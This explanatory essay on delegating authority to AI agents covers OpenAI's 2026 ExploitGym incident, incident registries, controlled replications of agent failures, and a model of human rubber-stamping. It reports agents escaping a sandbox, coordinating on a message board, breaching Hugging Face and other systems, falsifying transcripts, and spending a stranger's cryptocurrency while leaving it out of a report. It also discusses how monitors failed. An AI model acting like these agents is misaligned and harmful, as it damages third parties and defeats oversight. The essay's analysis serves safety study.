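That company was Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was running the agents in ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The main model was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol.

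The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board, and agents on the internet without permission | Did not make its significance clear to the leaders of the July response |
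| 27 June | Responders had traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board | Advised that nobody needed to stop the run |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of a shared internal service, which had failed | Took the service offline and closed the gaps they had found |
| 7 July | The service was running again, with no monitoring of the agents' reasoning in this evaluation | Restarted cybersecurity evaluations |
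| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | Asked Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert pointed to unusual activity | Began to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials linked the agents to the breach | Told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

The entry for 27 June is the most damaging. OpenAI states that responders had identified the message board by then, but that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of it on 5 and 6 July. Either the information had not been passed on far enough in more than a week, or nobody had thought it worth passing on. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post published the same day that they "should" have.

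Staff may also have raised wider concerns. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, five people told Reuters that worries about security had reached OpenAI's executives and board. The sources also said that researchers often changed internal testing tools without a strict security check each time. OpenAI says it reviews the security of these tools periodically. The sources are anonymous, and their complaints do not show that anyone warned management about this evaluation.

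### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments. About 1,200 of them communicated on the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Assuming OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, those on the board were at most about 6% of the total. Some agents that found the board declined to take part.

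The agents that caused trouble mostly had tasks they could not complete. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore nearly fifty times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. The benchmark's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible, but OpenAI investigated this only after the incident, when it could have done so before.

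METR's review is good evidence of what the agents did, but poor evidence of who allowed it. OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were out of scope. Three researchers, one of them from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It says that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting such reviews affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

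The records may be flawed. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate the records, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if they refer to different logs, but outsiders cannot check this.

METR has since called for independent investigations that also cover root causes and whether a developer's remedies would address them. According to The Decoder, METR thinks such an investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI has started a pilot that gives METR and three other organisations access to its internal systems. Inc. Russia reports that one of them, Apollo Research, may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can still withhold material.

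### Who heard about it, and when

Hugging Face found the intrusion first. It reported an unknown attacker to law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The notice described an attack by an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI staff had found that agents had taken over one of the company's internal services, but no one at OpenAI connected that takeover to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July.

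On 30 July, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure that the agents had also accessed four other public services. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to a Reuters report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

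Some of these later cases involved ordinary tasks. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes models that OpenAI had asked to look up public data but that instead took non-public records from live systems. Another model ran out of funds for a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report. OpenAI can attribute the Hugging Face attack partly to a test that asked agents to hack, but it had not asked the models looking up public data to do so.

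California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks. The filing names Australian government websites among the targets. It also describes unauthorised access to foreign government databases with sensitive health information, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Patients whose records are in such a database have no reason to suspect OpenAI's tests, so if the agency holding the records misses an intrusion, they depend on the developer to report it promptly.

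The lawsuit may produce information that OpenAI has not volunteered, such as who approved the restart on 7 July. The state says it has received very little so far. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the state's claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI calls its effort "extensive and transparent", and points to its technical report and the organisations it has notified.

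### Misconfigured tests

Anthropic, developer of the Claude models, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had hacked real systems during pre-deployment testing. The timing suggests that developers found some of these cases only once they had a reason to look.

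If an agent can reach real systems because somebody set up a test wrongly, the organisation has given it that access by mistake, much as PocketOS did when it left a powerful token in a file. This kind of mistake is easier to prevent than an escape through an unknown flaw, because a second person can check what the agent is able to reach before the run starts.

In a post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Both steps withdrew authority from agents. Halting evaluations also means that a developer learns less about what its models can do.

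Responsibility is harder to assign when a developer contracts out its testing. If a developer gives a testing firm a model with its safeguards off, and the firm's network turns out to have a route to the internet, each can blame the other, because the developer chose how freely the model could act and the firm chose what it could reach. Chang argues that employers that use Workday keep control even if they never exercise it, and the same is true of the developer here. The firm would share the blame, and it may be the only party in a position to notice the mistake in time.

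### Containment failure or delegation

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident supports treating it as a failure of containment rather than a case of delegation. Nobody at the company gave the agents access to Hugging Face. The agents had no direct internet connection, OpenAI meant them to work separately, and they got out through previously unknown software flaws.

By contrast, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. No court has tested these allegations.

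OpenAI granted its agents some of their authority, which the containment reading leaves out, although that reading is right about Hugging Face. The company let tens of thousands of agents work without a person approving their steps, and it allowed some of them to reason for far longer than its products permit. OpenAI found that agents that worked longer were more likely to end up on the message board, so the length of a run is part of an agent's authority. The agents stole some of their access, but they built the first message board, in May, with shared credentials that OpenAI had given them and without exploiting a flaw.

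OpenAI's best defence is that it cannot measure a dangerous ability with every safeguard on, because testers learn little about a model's ability to attack if it refuses to try. That justifies removing the filters that block hacking, but not running the test without a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning and alerts a person, since an alert by itself does not change the score. OpenAI already had such monitors on most of its internal coding work. It says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may make the monitors look better than they were, because the company had since improved its techniques with hindsight. But some agents wrote openly that they were attacking a third party, and even a fairly crude monitor might have caught that.

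The choice of safeguards also mattered. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models could become over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation when they ran with the instructions and software from its products. Some risk remains at this scale, because if 5% of 20,000 agents would otherwise misbehave, a hundredfold reduction still leaves ten, any one of which could start a message board.

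Before the warnings began, OpenAI had tested its sandbox, the isolated computers on which the agents worked, and had some reason to trust it. Letting agents act alone there was optimistic but defensible. By 7 July the company had found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, and it restarted the evaluations without monitoring the agents' reasoning. The restart was over-delegation, because the evidence then supported, at most, letting agents act unless stopped, with somebody in a position to stop them.

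To its credit, OpenAI closed the gaps it knew about before restarting, but the agents then got out through a different one. Its staff treated the gap as the problem. They should have worried more that the agents were searching for gaps, because they could find another that nobody had closed.

OpenAI's account also differs from Robodebt, where officials hid warnings from decision-makers, because OpenAI says its warnings were never brought together in one place. California disputes this account and accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That is a reasonable complaint about enforcement, but it doesn't address whether the restart was justified.

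The law may not settle the dispute. Fortune (2026) notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI's agents count as entities in their own right or as an extension of the company. Air Canada made a version of the separate-entity argument about its chatbot and lost, though only before a small-claims tribunal. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins points out that hacking is a crime only when somebody does it knowingly. An organisation can give an agent too much authority without intending harm, so a decision not to prosecute would be weak evidence that it had delegated appropriately.

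### Taking authority back

OpenAI withdrew authority from its agents in steps. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models involved. But a company cannot stop a model completely until it knows everywhere the model is running, and on 29 July staff found one more version and shut it down.

The company also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for completed tasks. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

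OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also setting out who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Because these rules concern supervision and the right to decide, OpenAI has in practice accepted that the problem was partly one of delegation, and not only of containment.

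The rules were soon tested. California alleges that on 20 September an agent got out of its sandbox during a training run and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If the alert was severe enough for the 30-minute rule to apply, that was four times the limit. Such a delay is a serious weakness in an arrangement that lets agents act unless someone stops them. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

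Later that month OpenAI shelved the October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal. Such test results are the right kind of evidence for this decision, and OpenAI acted on them before granting the model authority. In June, by contrast, staff had seen agents exceed their scope during an evaluation and let it continue. By September OpenAI had other reasons to be careful, as investigations were under way and it was preparing a stock market listing, but its decision can be sound even if its motives were mixed.

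A decision about whether to release a model protects customers more than it protects outsiders. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage in July, so no rule about releases would have kept it away from Hugging Face.

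## Collections of incidents and controlled replications

An incident collection gathers hundreds of reports and labels them the same way, so readers can compare cases that no single inquiry, court or company would examine together. But its compilers can use only what somebody has published. Researchers can overcome part of this limit with a controlled replication, in which they rebuild a reported incident on isolated computers, run AI agents through it repeatedly and change one thing at a time.

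### How compilers build a collection

People who compile incident collections search for reports, merge those about the same event, decide which events qualify and label them. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, press reports and court records, and found 602 candidates. After merging 115 duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. They included an event only if they could open a web page about it and quote a supporting sentence. Each event counts once, however many people it affected.

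The registry leaves out conventional software that ranks people or decides who is eligible, so it would exclude MiDAS and the Dutch risk model, although the public knows far more about them than about most agent incidents.

A quotation proves only that someone made a claim. The AI-generated summary in the OECD incident monitor's entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports the deletion of all backups and "significant data loss". Railway later said that the customer recovered everything. The summary names the model and the code editor but omits the token and Railway's immediate deletion, so a reader would probably blame the model for the whole incident.

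Errors in incident records are common. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, used language models to check 253 records against the most detailed sources available. They corrected 76, usually for a wrong number, date or model name. Two more conflicted with their sources. According to one of these, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

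Incident totals also depend on which companies publish reports. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of the 24 cases that METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from a post by OpenAI. This split is much better evidence of how much each company publishes than of whose agents behave worse. METR says it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

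### From 8% to 54%

In 336 of the registry's records, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of those involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues gave each record one of four autonomy labels. An assistant works within a user's request, and an approval-gated system has an explicit confirmation step. A semi-autonomous system takes several consequential steps within a task a user has delegated, as Replit's agent did at SaaStr. A fully autonomous system keeps acting without a person's approval at the time.

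| Autonomy label | Records | Of these, reports from real use | Records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) |
| Approval-gated | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 (31%) | 40 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 (56%) | 32 (54%) |

The rise in the last column may not mean that autonomy makes agents far more harmful, because the column before it, which counts reports from real use, rises in almost the same way. These reports cover attacks or attempted attacks in the wild and failures that had no attacker. The other records are mostly demonstrations, in which a researcher showed that a weakness existed or reported it to the vendor, and these seldom have a victim. Only 3 of the 242 demonstrations involved realised harm, compared with 78 of the 94 reports from real use.

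The steady increase disappears when demonstrations are excluded. Among the remaining records, harm appears in 6 of 7 for assistants, 2 of 2 for approval-gated systems, 40 of 52 for semi-autonomous systems and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous ones. In a separate calculation on the whole registry, Kumar and colleagues gave every autonomy group the same mix of disclosure types. The shares of records with harm were then 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%.

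These figures also do not show that autonomy is harmless. If autonomous agents do cause more damage, more of their records will come from real use, and evening out the mix of records will remove part of the effect one wants to measure. Two reports from real use are also far too few to support any conclusion about approval.

The labels may make approval look more effective than it is. Kumar and colleagues based each label on what the agent did in the incident, not on its official settings. An agent that skipped a required sign-off, as Kiro did, would presumably be labelled as more autonomous, so some failures of approval would appear in another row.

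### The missing totals

Estimating how often agents cause harm requires knowing how many tasks they carried out at each level, including those that went well. None of the three collections discussed here includes that number.

The registry has 40 records of harm for semi-autonomous systems and 32 for fully autonomous ones. Comparing how often each kind causes harm also requires knowing how many tasks each carried out. Suppose that semi-autonomous systems carried out 100 million tasks and that every harmful event reached the registry. Fully autonomous systems would then have caused harm eight times as often per task if they carried out 10 million tasks, but about a twelfth as often if they carried out a billion.

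The 54% is a share of published records, so it is not a failure rate either. If researchers published another 59 harmless demonstrations on fully autonomous systems, it would fall to 27% without any agent becoming safer. Harmless records have already lowered the overall share. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm, and without them the share would be 31% instead of 24%.

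In *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Basu quotes Sean McGregor, founder of the AI Incident Database, who contrasts AI with aviation, where the government collects accident data and knows how safe flying is per mile. Reports alone are not enough to measure safety this way, because NASA warns that reports to its voluntary aviation safety system cannot be used to estimate how often incidents occur overall.

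An incident rate for agents could use tasks as the equivalent of miles driven. The count would need to separate tasks by authority level and access, because an agent that corrects a spelling mistake has much less chance to do damage than one that moves a database. Companies that host agents probably have the logs to make such a count.

More than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, have proposed a common reporting framework, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Participating companies would have to disclose certain agent mishaps and preserve detailed records of them. This would improve the accounts of failures, but calculating failure rates would also require the companies to publish how many tasks their agents had carried out.

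### Twelve failures at low and high autonomy

Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon studied 695 incidents but did not try to estimate rates. They searched 3,754 records in two public databases for those that involved agents. When they checked a random sample of 280 records that the search had passed over, 23 qualified, which suggests that it missed about 230 in all. All 23 fitted their existing types of failure.

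Human labellers placed 453 of these incidents at low autonomy and 242 at high autonomy. Two researchers independently labelled 139 of the incidents and agreed closely.

Their finding that all twelve types of failure occur at both levels is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they derived the types from a collection of mostly low-autonomy cases. They acknowledge that a collection with more autonomous agents might have produced different types.

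The differences within each type are more useful. One type covers systems that do more than the user asked. At low autonomy, an image tool lightened a student's skin when she wanted a more professional photograph, but she could discard the result. At high autonomy, a user asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it spent about $31 of the user's money on a dozen.

High-autonomy failures also affected people who had nothing to do with the agent. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore their place. Other failures caused lasting data loss. Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition while clearing one project's temporary files, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. Agents could also be hard to stop. An Australian telecommunications company's software kept sending technicians out by mistake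 while staff tried to stop it.

In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of these were at high autonomy. This happened in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and about 1% of the others. Wang, Zhu and colleagues draw no conclusion about how common this is in practice, but the difference is what one would expect when an agent takes many steps between human checks.

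The study cannot show which increase in authority matters most. Its high-autonomy group includes both agents whose proposals a person approves and agents that nobody supervises, so it covers at least three of the four authority levels. The incidents span 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy ones fall mostly in the later years, so some of the contrast may reflect differences between older and newer products.

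The type closest to over-delegation is the gradual extension of permissions beyond their original purpose, which appears in 44 incidents. Kiro's inherited access is one example. But 16 of the 44 involved systems with low autonomy, which can also have too much access. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, only answered questions, but it kept returning material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private.

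### Harm without an attacker

Wang, Alam and colleagues, a separate team at Texas A&M University, also built a catalogue. It contains 199 eligible incidents in which an agent's action caused harm or helped an attacker. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, or from about one a month to nearly eight. Those with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59.

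This is a large increase, but it has the same problem as the registry's percentages. If companies gave agents ten times as much work in 2026, the failure rate per task may have fallen. Journalists may also have become quicker to report such stories.

Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in real use, 62 had no attacker. By contrast, 88 of the 89 weaknesses that security researchers demonstrated on real products involved one. An organisation that prepared only for attacks would not have been ready for most of the harmful incidents in the catalogue. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because a deleted database is easy to notice, whereas the victim of a quiet theft may never find out or may prefer not to disclose it.

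Unchecked authority caused 21 of the 72 harmful incidents, second only to acting on the wrong target, which caused 23. The catalogue defines unchecked authority as a high-impact action without the confirmation, limit or narrower scope that a human process would require. The labelling rules allowed this cause only when no other fitted, so excessive authority probably played a part in more than 21 incidents. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong database would be labelled as acting on the wrong target, even though it had also been given access to that database.

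Two language models from different companies labelled each incident, and a third chose the label where they differed. When the third model labelled the 72 harmful incidents again without access to the first labels, it assigned the same cause to only 55. The figure of 21 could therefore easily be off by several in either direction. The finding about attackers is more reliable, because those labels matched in 66 of the 72. One of the researchers also read 30 incidents from the wider collection and agreed with every label, although agreeing with a label is easier than arriving at it independently.

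### Rebuilding the Replit incident

A catalogue can list the cause that a report blames, but it cannot test whether the report is right. Wang, Alam and colleagues developed a system called ROGUE-AI for that purpose. It builds each incident twice, once with the blamed hazard and once without it. For the deletion of SaaStr's database, it works like this:

1. The agent's instructions declare a code freeze. A user then reports that a search feature in a demonstration app is broken.
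2. In the incident version, the project's tests use the same database as the live site. An agent that runs the tests to check its repair wipes 1,206 live records.
3. The matched control has the same instructions, task and code, but the tests use a temporary database.
4. Agents work through both versions several times. Ordinary code then inspects the database, because agents sometimes misreport what they have done.

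The effect of the hazard is the difference between two harm rates:

effect = harm rate with the hazard − harm rate without it

Current models wiped the live records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. Because the researchers decided which sessions contained the hazard, this difference does not depend on what people chose to publish. The result varied by model, and GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in 60 further sessions, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

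The rebuild supports the view that access to live data made the mistake at SaaStr damaging. Agents with the same instructions and the same reason to run the tests lost no live data when they could not reach it. The rebuild cannot show what happened inside Replit's own system, because the researchers had neither its logs nor the original session.

In the replication of the Kiro outage, by contrast, no model deleted the environment. Published accounts describe the harmful command but little of what led up to it, so the researchers had to guess the context, and their result does not clear Amazon or its agent.

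ROGUE-AI reports reproducing the harm in 89% of its 108 replications, but in the main runs the five current models caused harm in 57 of them (53%). The others counted in the 89% reproduced the harm only with older or weaker models, or after further adjustments.

### Five models with unchecked authority

Nineteen replications concerned unchecked authority, and each model ran every version three times.

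| Model | Harm with the hazard | Harm in the controls | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 32% | 0% | 32 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 43% | 2% | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 3% | 26 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44% | 3% | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 0% | 43 |

Every incident session contained a trap that had already caught a real agent, so these failure rates do not represent ordinary work, but they do show that the trap mattered for all five models. Across all 108 replications, differences between the rebuilt situations explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the models explained only 2%. For an organisation choosing among these five models, deciding what the agent can access is probably more important than deciding which model to buy.

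Access that someone has left in place can be enough for an AI agent to enter a restricted area. In a replication of an incident at an Australian health statistics portal, the browser still held a saved sign-in. Agents used it to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, but in none of the 30 control sessions.

Written rules offered little protection. In the replications where models failed most often, they still caused harm in 67% to 80% of sessions when the user's message restated the rule. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence worked better. It reduced harm to 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the other models still caused harm in up to 62% of sessions.

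The researchers also rebuilt the first stage of the Hugging Face incident with 70 agents, half of which could not finish their task. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 stuck agents posted requests for help. None posted when the file listed a read-only page instead. In another version, the instructions forbade agents to message each other, but 39 of the 50 stuck agents did. That version also included a sentence about scoring that is not in the original reports, which may have added to the pressure.

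### An approver who makes no mistakes

User confirmation removed the harm. Each of the five models ran 27 sessions in which a simulated user had to approve certain actions, and no harm occurred in any session.

The simulated user always correctly identified which actions the task required and approved only those. It never tired or approved requests without checking them. The result is therefore an upper limit on what approval could achieve, and real reviewers do much worse.

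Confirmation may also have reduced the share of tasks that GPT-5.6-luna completed. The model completed 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence. The other four models completed a larger share with confirmation than without. The two conditions used different sets of tasks, so it is hard to tell how much confirmation affected completion.

Limits outside the model do not depend on anyone paying attention. When narrower credentials, spending caps and similar checks were in place, the five models caused harm in 26 of 730 sessions (less than 4%). But a limit works only if it covers the right actions. When the researchers changed the form of the same harm slightly, it occurred in 98 of 352 sessions (about 28%).

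### How much weight the three studies can bear

All three studies are 2026 preprints that had not been formally peer reviewed when they appeared. They also draw on many of the same events, and all three include the SaaStr deletion, so findings that agree are partly based on the same cases.

People assigned the registry's original labels, and a second reviewer checked all 487 records but could see those labels. Kumar and colleagues therefore have no measure of how often two people working independently would agree. They also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, so it benefits if agents look dangerous. They repeatedly warn against reading the percentages as risks, and these warnings are more credible because they go against that interest.

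ROGUE-AI uses language models both to label the incidents and to build the replications. As a check, a model from another company rebuilt 11 incidents without access to the first versions. The share of harmful sessions was almost the same, at 11 of 30 in the new versions and 11 of 33 in the old. But in 5 of the 11 cases, the incident repeated in one version and not in the other. The totals are therefore more reliable than the result for any single incident.

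### Who granted the authority

The registry's public website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), describes each record as covering what the agent could access and whether a safeguard existed and worked. In the version that Kumar and colleagues analysed, the agent's tool access was unknown in all 487 records. For 390 of them, sources gave no information about how any control had performed. Too few sources described the agent's authority for the researchers to analyse it, and compilers cannot supply details that the original reports omit.

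Wang, Zhu and colleagues list facts missing from the two databases they used, including the agent's level of autonomy, the number of actions since a person was last involved, whether a checkpoint existed and whether anyone could undo the result. These facts would make it much easier to assign an incident to one of the four authority levels.

Their list still omits who granted the authority and what that person knew about the system's errors at the time. Without those two facts, nobody can tell over-delegation from a reasonable decision that turned out badly. Replications cannot supply them either. ROGUE-AI can show that running tests on a live database is dangerous, but not who at a company connected the tests to the database, or whether a colleague had objected.

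## Whether a human reviewer really limits the system

When Wang, Alam and colleagues made their AI agents ask a simulated user for approval, no agent caused harm, but that user never tired and never misjudged a request. Real reviewers usually have more cases than they have time to check. In the 1990s, economists modelled how this affects decisions between managers and subordinates, and their model fits AI systems rather well.

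### A model of rubber-stamping

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain how somebody can hold formal authority over a decision without real authority. Their model has a principal, who has the right to decide, and an agent, who investigates possible projects and recommends one. The principal can investigate too. She learns what the projects are worth with probability E, which depends on her effort, and the agent learns it with probability e. This leads to one of three outcomes:

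- With probability E, the principal is informed. She picks the project she prefers, whatever the agent recommends.
- With probability (1 − E)e, only the agent is informed. The principal accepts his recommendation, because her own guess would probably be worse.
- With probability (1 − E)(1 − e), neither is informed and nothing happens.

The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e, although the principal could overrule him every time.

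The model also predicts how hard she will look. Let B be the value to her of her preferred project, and α the share of B that she can expect from the agent's preferred project. If g(E) is the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

and she investigates until a little more effort would cost as much as it gains:

(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

The left side shrinks as the agent becomes better informed or his interests move closer to the principal's. If αe rises from 0.5 to 0.95, her gain from being informed falls from 50% of B to 5%. A sensible principal therefore checks a good agent less. By the same reasoning, a reviewer has less reason to look closely as an AI system improves, so its remaining errors are more likely to get past her.

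### A day with 400 cases

Suppose a reviewer has eight hours to approve or reject 400 proposals from an AI system. That gives her 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, she can do 32 in a day, so E is 32/400, or 8%. The system always has a proposal, so e is 1, and it holds real authority over the other 92%:

(1 − 0.08) × 1 = 0.92

If a proper check takes 15 minutes, one reviewer working an eight-hour day can check 32 of 400 daily cases, leaving 368 without a proper check. The organisation can truthfully report that a person approved all 400, but checking them all properly would take 100 hours of work a day, or twelve and a half reviewers.

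If the system made proposals in only 90% of cases and passed the rest to staff, its share would fall to about 83%. Increasing the time for checking would help more.

How she divides her day also matters. If she gives every case 72 seconds, she may not check any of them properly. If she checks 32 at random and the system is wrong in 5% of cases, her sample will contain, on average, between one and two of the day's 20 errors. If somebody can identify 32 cases that contain half the errors, she can find ten in the same time. An organisation that can't afford more reviewers should therefore improve how it selects the cases they review.

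### Where the model may not fit

The 8% figure is based on the assumption that a check reveals either everything or nothing. Real reviewers learn something from a glance, and 72 seconds is enough to notice a refund of £9,000 for a £9 item. On the other hand, an informed principal in the model always acts on what she knows, whereas an employee who has found an error may still approve the proposal because disagreeing means filling in a form or missing a target. The organisation is the real principal, and the reviewer is another subordinate whose interests may differ from the organisation's.

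A more important assumption is that the uninformed principal approves the agent's proposal. Aghion and Tirole note that this depends on her preferring any serious proposal to doing nothing. If one of the projects could harm her, and the agent can prove what each is worth, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled out the harmful one. An organisation can do the same by treating unchecked proposals as rejected. The reviewer then keeps control over cases she has no time to check, but a backlog builds up.

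The model also includes a form of delegation that resembles the authority level "acts unless stopped". The agent starts without approval, and the principal can intervene later at a cost, which she does only when the loss is larger than that cost. For example, if reversing a decision takes £30 of staff time, an organisation that counts only its own costs will let an error stand if it loses only £20 from it, even if the customer minds a great deal.

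Adding a second reviewer may help less than it seems. When several principals share the gain from a good decision, each has less reason to investigate and can hope that another will. Aghion and Tirole find that, with the simplest cost function, adding principals reduces total checking.

One of their conclusions does not apply to software. They argue that a firm should always overload its managers somewhat, because subordinates who expect to get their way put more effort into investigating. A claims program does not investigate more thoroughly when nobody overrules it, so its owner loses control without gaining that benefit.

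### PxDx: 1.2 seconds per denial

The US health insurer Cigna has a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which compares the treatment on a medical claim with a list of diagnoses that justify it. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

Internal documents seen by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum show that these doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described selecting 50 claims at a time and submitting them in ten seconds. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that PxDx denials were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

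At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. According to a later ProPublica report reposted by PNHP, Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 allowed four minutes for a prior authorisation, a decision made in advance on whether to cover an expensive treatment. One doctor recalled that colleagues thought even that was too short to do the job well. If a proper check takes four minutes, 100 hours is enough for 1,500 claims, or 0.5% of the total. In the model's terms, E is then at most 0.005, and the software holds real authority over at least 99.5% of the denials. The comparison is rough because a vitamin D test is simpler than most prior authorisations, but even at ten seconds per claim, reviewers could have checked only 12% in that time.

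The software applied a fixed list, so the people who wrote the list held the real authority. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Its staff estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and they acknowledged "a negative customer experience" in their presentation. Cigna added the test knowing this, and that decision probably affected patients more than anything a medical director did later.

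PxDx also shows why the default for unreviewed claims matters. Cigna had previously paid many of these small claims without looking at them, because a review cost more than the bill. Under the new system, the patient or the provider paid for unreviewed claims instead of the insurer, and doctors had no more time to review them than before.

### Cigna's reply

In a press release of July 2023, Cigna (2023) objected to "inaccurate" portrayals of the process. Cigna says that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that its denials are less than 1% of all claims. The review happens after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from getting care. Providers can resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and those in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a denied one. The company also says that the software matches codes and involves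 no algorithms or AI. (Matching codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though a very simple one.)

The 94% is a fair point about the system as a whole, but the dispute is about the other 6%. For those, the Becker's article *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* relays the company's account that a physician reviews each claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time. Cigna and its former doctor agree on the batches of 50 but disagree about what the physician does with them. Cigna's public explanation doesn't give a figure for the time spent on each claim. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied the paragraph containing the 1.2-second figure but admitted that it had used PxDx to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

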